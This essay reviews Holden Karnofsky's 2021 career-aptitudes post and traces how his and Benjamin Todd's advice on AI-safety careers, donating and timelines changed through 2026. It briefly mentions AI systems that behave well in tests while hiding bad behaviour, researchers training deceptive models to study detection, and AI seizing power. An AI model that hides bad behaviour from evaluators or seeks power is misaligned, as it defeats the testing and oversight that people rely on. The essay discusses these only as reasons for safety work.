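The reader who had found the post unwelcoming supported EA but was ambivalent about longtermism. They asked why Karnofsky had written only for longtermists when most of the aptitudes would suit anyone trying to do good, and compared this to addressing career advice to women when gender mattered in only a few places. Karnofsky said he had done most of his thinking on longtermism, and that longtermist career choices were probably the most frustrating. He also wasn't sure how much of the advice would generalise, and he regretted having put the reader off. The complaint seems fair about the aptitudes, but the seven contributions are harder to separate from longtermism because several consist of spreading or strengthening it.

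The same reader thought Karnofsky had neglected for-profit founders, even though Open Philanthropy and much of the EA world existed only because some people had become very rich and given money away. Karnofsky replied that he had recommended start-ups as a way to learn, but agreed that he should have been clearer about their other benefits, and added a sentence mentioning philanthropy. The new sentence corrects the omission, but it doesn't answer the reader's harder question of whether EAs should try to become rich themselves or can easily enough win over people who are already becoming rich.

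A reader also offered a counterexample to Karnofsky's advice to wait for an organisation that you badly want to create. The reader observed that charities started with help from Charity Entrepreneurship had done better than one would expect from this advice, and suggested that good ideas, careful selection and training might make up for the lack of a strong desire. If so, the advice applies mainly to people founding something without such help.

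Another reader proposed negotiation as a tenth aptitude. They imagined an AI company in 2050 that needs far more computing power and must decide what to tell its investors, rival companies and the American and Chinese governments. Karnofsky's list covers the managers, researchers, engineers and security experts such a company would need, but nobody whose main skill is reconciling conflicting interests. Karnofsky liked the idea but said he had tried to list aptitudes that people can test early and build a career around, whereas negotiation usually develops later, as people rise in management or government. This explains the omission, but a beginner who followed the list could still overlook a skill that later proves crucial.

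### Reactions to the aptitude-agnostic vision

The vision itself attracted much less discussion. One reader compared it to the Forum post *Illegible impact is still impact*. Impact is "legible" if it is easy to measure and we have reason to link the measure to good outcomes. Lives saved, money donated and jobs at EA organisations are legible. Illegible impact includes voting on Forum posts, helping a depressed friend who later finds a better job and donates more, and filling a seat at a talk, which encourages the speaker to continue. The post argues that EA would achieve less if people stopped doing such things. The reader thought Karnofsky's examples might be better than the post's.

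The impact of organising events and donating is probably easier to see than that of the other activities on Karnofsky's list, since an organiser can see whether people return to an event and a donor knows how much she gave. The idea of illegible impact explains why people might undervalue the other activities, but it can't show that any item on the list is valuable, because a useless activity can be as hard to measure as a useful one.

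A reader was also surprised that Karnofsky hadn't suggested donating to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for longtermist projects. The post mentions the fund only as a source of money for people who want to try research. Karnofsky said he named no funds as places to donate because their appeal changes, which makes sense in a post that people still recommend years later. But the omission left donors in 2021 without an option that the reader considered competitive with investing or a donor lottery.

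Daniel strongly agreed with the claim about readiness to switch and quoted it in full as one of the parts of the post that seemed most true. Daniel also thought that reading such a post in 2016 could have prevented many career mistakes, but was very unsure of having good intuitions about careers. Daniel gave no argument for the claim, so the endorsement adds one experienced person's impression to Karnofsky's own.

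Elsewhere on the Forum, a writer was much less hopeful about careers that people hadn't chosen carefully for impact. They suspected that an anthropologist would have to do more good than 90% of anthropologists, and probably more than 99%, to match the median operations employee at an EA organisation. This is also a guess, and the comparison differs from Karnofsky's. He compared a thriving outsider with an insider who was barely coping, whereas this writer's insider was doing an average job.

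## What has changed in the advice since 2021?

Three months after the career post, Karnofsky still had little concrete to suggest. His *Call to Vigilance* (September 2021) closed a series of essays arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He thought it was often unclear which actions would help and which would do harm, so he ended without the usual call to action. Instead, he asked readers to learn about AI, science and national security, meet others with the same concerns, and move their careers in a relevant direction when they saw a chance. He also offered a form for recording their skills, because he was often looking for a particular kind of person in his job and didn't know who was out there.

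Karnofsky's form filled a gap in the aptitude-agnostic vision by registering people who were ready to leave their jobs, so that others would know to contact them. In June 2024 he added a note directing readers to a census that 80,000 Hours was preparing, which he described as more up to date and more likely to be actively used than his form.

### A higher bar for spreading ideas

Karnofsky continued the advice on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (January 2023), he said that practically everyone could help by talking to friends or writing for people they know. However, he wanted listeners to understand the problem well enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, not merely agree that "AI safety is important".

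He set a high bar because a conversation can backfire. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it in haste could be dangerous. You start with the first claim because your friend won't care about the second unless they accept the first. But the first is also easier to understand, so your friend may accept it, miss the second, and try to make sure that the right people build powerful AI before anyone else does.

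Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, in which what matters is who gets there first. In the "caution" frame, everybody could lose if the builders make a mistake. He accepts parts of both frames but expects people to overrate competition, especially in governments used to worrying about rival countries. He had seen the failure happen in several important cases but gave no examples, so readers can't judge how common it is.

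Even a low rate of failure could matter. If twenty conversations lead three people to work on safety and one to join the race, they do harm overall when the racer does more than three times as much harm as each of the others does good. To reduce this risk, Karnofsky suggests explaining early on that an AI with goals of its own could harm the people who built it, which gives even the winner of a race a reason to slow down. He also wants people to understand that an AI could behave well in tests because it has learned to hide bad behaviour. These ideas take time to explain, so he prefers repeated conversations with people who already listen to you over posts designed to go viral, an approach that suits the friends and colleagues he had in mind in 2021.

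### What remained of the seven contributions?

A month later, in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (February 2023), Karnofsky wrote that the biggest opportunities come from full-time work, or the money people make from it, because people are "generally far better at their jobs than they are at anything else". He listed eight kinds of work, including safety research, information security, government and forecasting. Unlike the 2021 post, this list starts from a cause, but he noted the skills each kind of work requires and marked several as suitable for generalists.

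He then listed what people could do if they weren't ready to change career. Some of it came from 2021.

| Contribution | 2021 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about the ideas | Included, about longtermism | Included and ranked first, about AI |
| Attending and hosting events | Included | Absent |
| Being a role model | Included | Absent |
| Being a vocal "customer" | Included | Absent |
| Raising children | Included | Absent |
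| Donating | Included | Included, with few obvious places to give |
| Readiness to switch | Included | Included, as keeping options open |
| Exploring possible careers | Absent | Included |
| Learning about AI and its risks | Absent | Included |
| Serving on boards | Absent | Included, for the few who get the chance |

Karnofsky didn't say he had changed his mind about the items missing in 2023, and the difference in audience probably explains most of the omissions. Events, role models and vocal customers all strengthen the EA community, and in 2021 he was writing on the EA Forum. In 2023 he was writing for anyone worried about AI, including people outside EA.

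Most of the additions prepare people for a job. Exploring careers means reading job postings and asking people what their days are like, and learning about AI means using current systems and reading about how they work. Board seats instead give people influence over a company. A governing board can replace the chief executive, and Karnofsky thought a company would find it hard to ignore public objections from an advisory board, which lacks that power. He knew of few people who were both prominent enough for an advisory board and well informed about AI risk.

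He still advised against rushing. He thought it better to stay out of AI and build skills than to take a job that was a mediocre fit, and he considered being ready to switch "well worth a lot of effort". He told people who did switch to "jog, don't sprint", working about as hard as they would in any other job, because he had seen all-out commitment damage people's judgement and mental health.

### More jobs, from an adviser with a stake in them

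By January 2024, Karnofsky could name specific employers. His *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* recommended the UK AI Safety Institute, fellowships that lead to policy jobs in Washington, three AI companies, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He mostly chose organisations with at least ten openings on 80,000 Hours' job board. Many of the jobs involved "evals", which test whether an AI system could do things like help somebody build a biological weapon. He hoped that a worrying result would eventually oblige a company to add protections or stop.

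Karnofsky asked readers who weren't suitable for a job themselves to spend ten minutes thinking of people who might be, and to write to them. This is perhaps the least demanding contribution he has suggested. It also gives the recipient a specific job to consider, and an employer will check whether they are good at it.

His fullest later statement on careers is an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He called the practical suggestions in his old essays the "lamest part" and said the situation had changed completely. He could now list 39 useful projects. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive people and then test ways to detect or stop the deception. He said research no longer took so much self-direction, since a new researcher could have a manager, a defined problem and a clear way to tell whether the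 solution worked. He also said founders were less sought after than five years earlier, since many good organisations already existed.

Karnofsky no longer told people to stay vigilant and wait. He could understand someone trying hard to find a job in AI safety and finding nothing they liked, but he called not having tried "insane". His advice about fit hadn't changed. Among jobs that seem competitive on impact, he would choose the one where you expect to thrive, and he told people not to take a job that didn't suit them.

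Karnofsky has a large personal interest in one of these employers, Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its co-founder and president, and he joined the company in 2025. In his 2023 and 2024 posts, he disclosed the marriage and a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023 he called it "a pretty reasonable take" that someone in an ordinary job at an AI company might do more harm than good. By 2025 he was arguing that even legal and business staff could help by making a careful company successful, since a leading company can develop cheap safety measures for its competitors to copy. That argument may be right, but his personal interest is a reason to discount it more than his claim that there are more openings, which readers can check on a job board.

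There are more openings now, but an applicant's odds of getting one may not have improved. Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that many of these jobs were very competitive, with many applicants for each place. Neither he nor Karnofsky gave a success rate, so the German medical student who applied for twenty posts without an offer couldn't tell from their accounts whether a second attempt would go better.

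Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that any one person's work on AI may be barely more likely to help than to harm. For instance, a measure that makes it harder for AI systems to seize power may make it easier for a few humans to do so. He still thought AI was probably the most important cause, but not by "orders and orders of magnitude". He recalled people saying it was crazy to work on GiveWell if you understood AI, but he believed GiveWell's success had later benefited AI safety. This supports his earlier view that doing something well creates unexpected opportunities, though his path from building a successful charity evaluator to running a foundation that funds AI safety is unusual.

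### Is there still time to build a skill?

In September 2021, Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. On that forecast, someone who began a ten-year apprenticeship in 2021 would probably finish it before transformative AI arrived.

Todd's figures in 2026 gave much more reason for urgency. Some of the forecasters whose records he most respected gave a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern an earlier milestone than Karnofsky's, because the wider effects would come after research was automated. But if Clark is right, a student who started a four-year degree in 2026 will probably still be studying when AI research is automated.

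Todd rewrote his career guide for these conditions, and the new edition appeared on 26 May 2026, ten years after the first, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks in terms of three scenarios:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do most work follows by about 2030.
- Shortages, such as a slower growth in computing power, delay automated research until the early 2030s.
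- Current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress slows for perhaps several decades.

Some people argue that everyone should act as if the first scenario is true, because in that case the world would be least prepared and each person's work would count for more. Todd replies that new graduates can do little in two years and could do far more later. He suggests that most people plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, with younger people leaning towards the middle scenario and people with established careers towards the first.

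This is the choice Linch raised about crunch time, except that the same work may count for more if the critical period comes early. Suppose someone can either start now or train for five years. Let *p* be the chance that the critical period is over before the training ends, *m* how many times as much the same work is worth if that happens, and *g* how many times as useful the training makes them. Starting now is worth *pm* + (1 − *p*) and training is worth *g*(1 − *p*), so training is better when *g* is greater than 1 + *pm*/(1 − *p*).

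If *p* is 50% and *m* is 2, training is worthwhile only if it makes the person more than three times as useful. A student who would become five times as useful should train, while a senior official who would become only 1.5 times as useful should act now. If *p* is 80%, the threshold rises to nine times, so the student should also act now.

The calculation assumes that the student can find useful work immediately. If nobody will hire them, starting now is worth almost nothing, and training is better whatever the forecast. Todd likewise recommends trying to find work first, by spending about three months on a crash course, conversations with people in the field, a piece of work to show employers, and as many applications as possible. He suggests that people who get no offers then spend one or two years learning a useful skill in a start-up, a government or another cause before looking again.

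One of Todd's examples fits his timelines badly. He said someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But a graduate who joined in 2026 wouldn't have that experience until 2036, after the critical years of his middle scenario. Long apprenticeships therefore now make sense mainly if progress turns out to be slow.

Waiting for a good fit still makes sense for somebody who is learning quickly and applying regularly, but the case for spending many years in an unrelated job before looking is now much weaker. Todd almost wishes he had moved into AI when 80,000 Hours first encouraged people to, around 2015 or 2016, because many who did are now senior in nonprofits, research teams and governments. The people he remembers are likely to be those who stayed and succeeded, so he may overestimate how much moving early would have helped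 him.

### Software engineering when AI writes code

Software engineering shows how quickly the value of an aptitude can change. In January 2024, Karnofsky called it "especially valuable right now" and said that applicants didn't necessarily need experience with AI. By May 2026, Todd was describing engineers as managing ten AI agents that produced code faster than people could check it. Engineers therefore felt busier than before, and those who could review code well had become more valuable.

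A beginner testing this aptitude now learns little from producing a working program, since an AI agent can do that. Being able to find what is wrong with a program is probably a better sign. Beginners may struggle to get experience of this, because Todd expects many organisations to employ more managers and fewer junior staff.

The rise in value may not last either. Todd compares it to bank tellers. Cash machines halved the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for another 20 years. Then customers moved to online banking, and the number of tellers has fallen a lot since. Engineers could have much less time. In Todd's illustration, AI that can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year can do 4% after one year, 32% after two and practically everything after three.

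In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd advises people to keep moving to whatever AI can't yet do. Karnofsky's aptitudes were meant to be useful across causes, and now they also have to stay useful as AI changes the tasks themselves. Broad aptitudes such as organisation building seem safer than narrow technical ones. In an 80,000 Hours survey of organisations it considers impactful, many said they most lacked people for operations, which is largely the same work as organisation building.

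### Do donors have better options?

Donors had few obvious options in 2021, and Karnofsky said in February 2023 that this was still true. On Cold Takes, he mentioned the Long-Term Future Fund, which his original post had left out, but suggested giving to it only "if you feel so moved". He also suggested investing money for later donations in something likely to grow if AI became much more capable. For example, a $10,000 investment might triple if AI advances quickly and halve if it doesn't, leaving the donor with $30,000 in the scenario where AI safety most needs money and $5,000 in the other. Karnofsky would do this only with money already set aside for giving, because the donor could lose it all.

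In 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that opportunities to donate were "probably better than ever". There were more useful projects, and it had become more awkward for one or two large funders to pay for everything. Open Philanthropy's money could create a real or perceived conflict of interest, because people associated it with him and therefore with Anthropic. An organisation that scrutinises AI companies has good reason to want other donors, so a modest gift may help it stay independent as well as fund its work.

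In 2026, Todd used METR as an example to show that money could still achieve something, though he didn't think it was the best place to give. METR had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. Money could help because METR competes with AI companies for people who could earn huge salaries and has to pay for computing power, though money alone wouldn't end the staff shortage.

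The prospects for donating have improved more clearly than those of any other item on the 2021 list. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that people who can't get direct work should seriously consider earning to give. Karnofsky first answered "maybe", because he thought AI companies offered many ordinary jobs that might count as direct work. When Wiblin pointed out that most people couldn't get a job at a company like Anthropic, Karnofsky agreed.

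### Is it still useful to be a visible longtermist?

The value of being a role model depends partly on what people think of the movement. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known person earning to give, and its foundation had become a major funder of longtermist projects. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

After FTX collapsed, somebody who told colleagues about longtermism might have to explain the collapse first. This makes the label less attractive, particularly to people who know nothing else about the movement. But a trustworthy colleague may do more to change a bad impression than to improve a good one, so the collapse could have made some role models more useful while making their task less pleasant. The loss of a large funder also made other donors more important.

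Neither of Karnofsky's early-2023 posts mentions FTX, so leaving role models off his list is weak evidence that he thought they had lost their value. Todd gave 80,000 Hours a different reason for moving away from building effective altruism. He had liked the idea of a community that could switch to whichever cause proved most pressing, but the case for working directly on AI grew stronger as his AI timelines shortened.

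People who follow the later advice don't need to call themselves longtermists. Someone who expects powerful AI within a decade can explain the danger to colleagues without asking them to care about the distant future. In 2025, Karnofsky doubted that more public discussion would make a great difference, and wondered whether people in AI safety were celebrating lower risk or just that others agreed with them. But a year later, Todd thought that few people had really absorbed what was happening, and that even correcting misconceptions on social media was useful.

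Todd also added building political support, which was on neither of Karnofsky's lists. He wants governments to be able to pause AI development for a year or two if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, and he doubts that companies would stop on their own. Such a pause needs support from people who will never work in AI.
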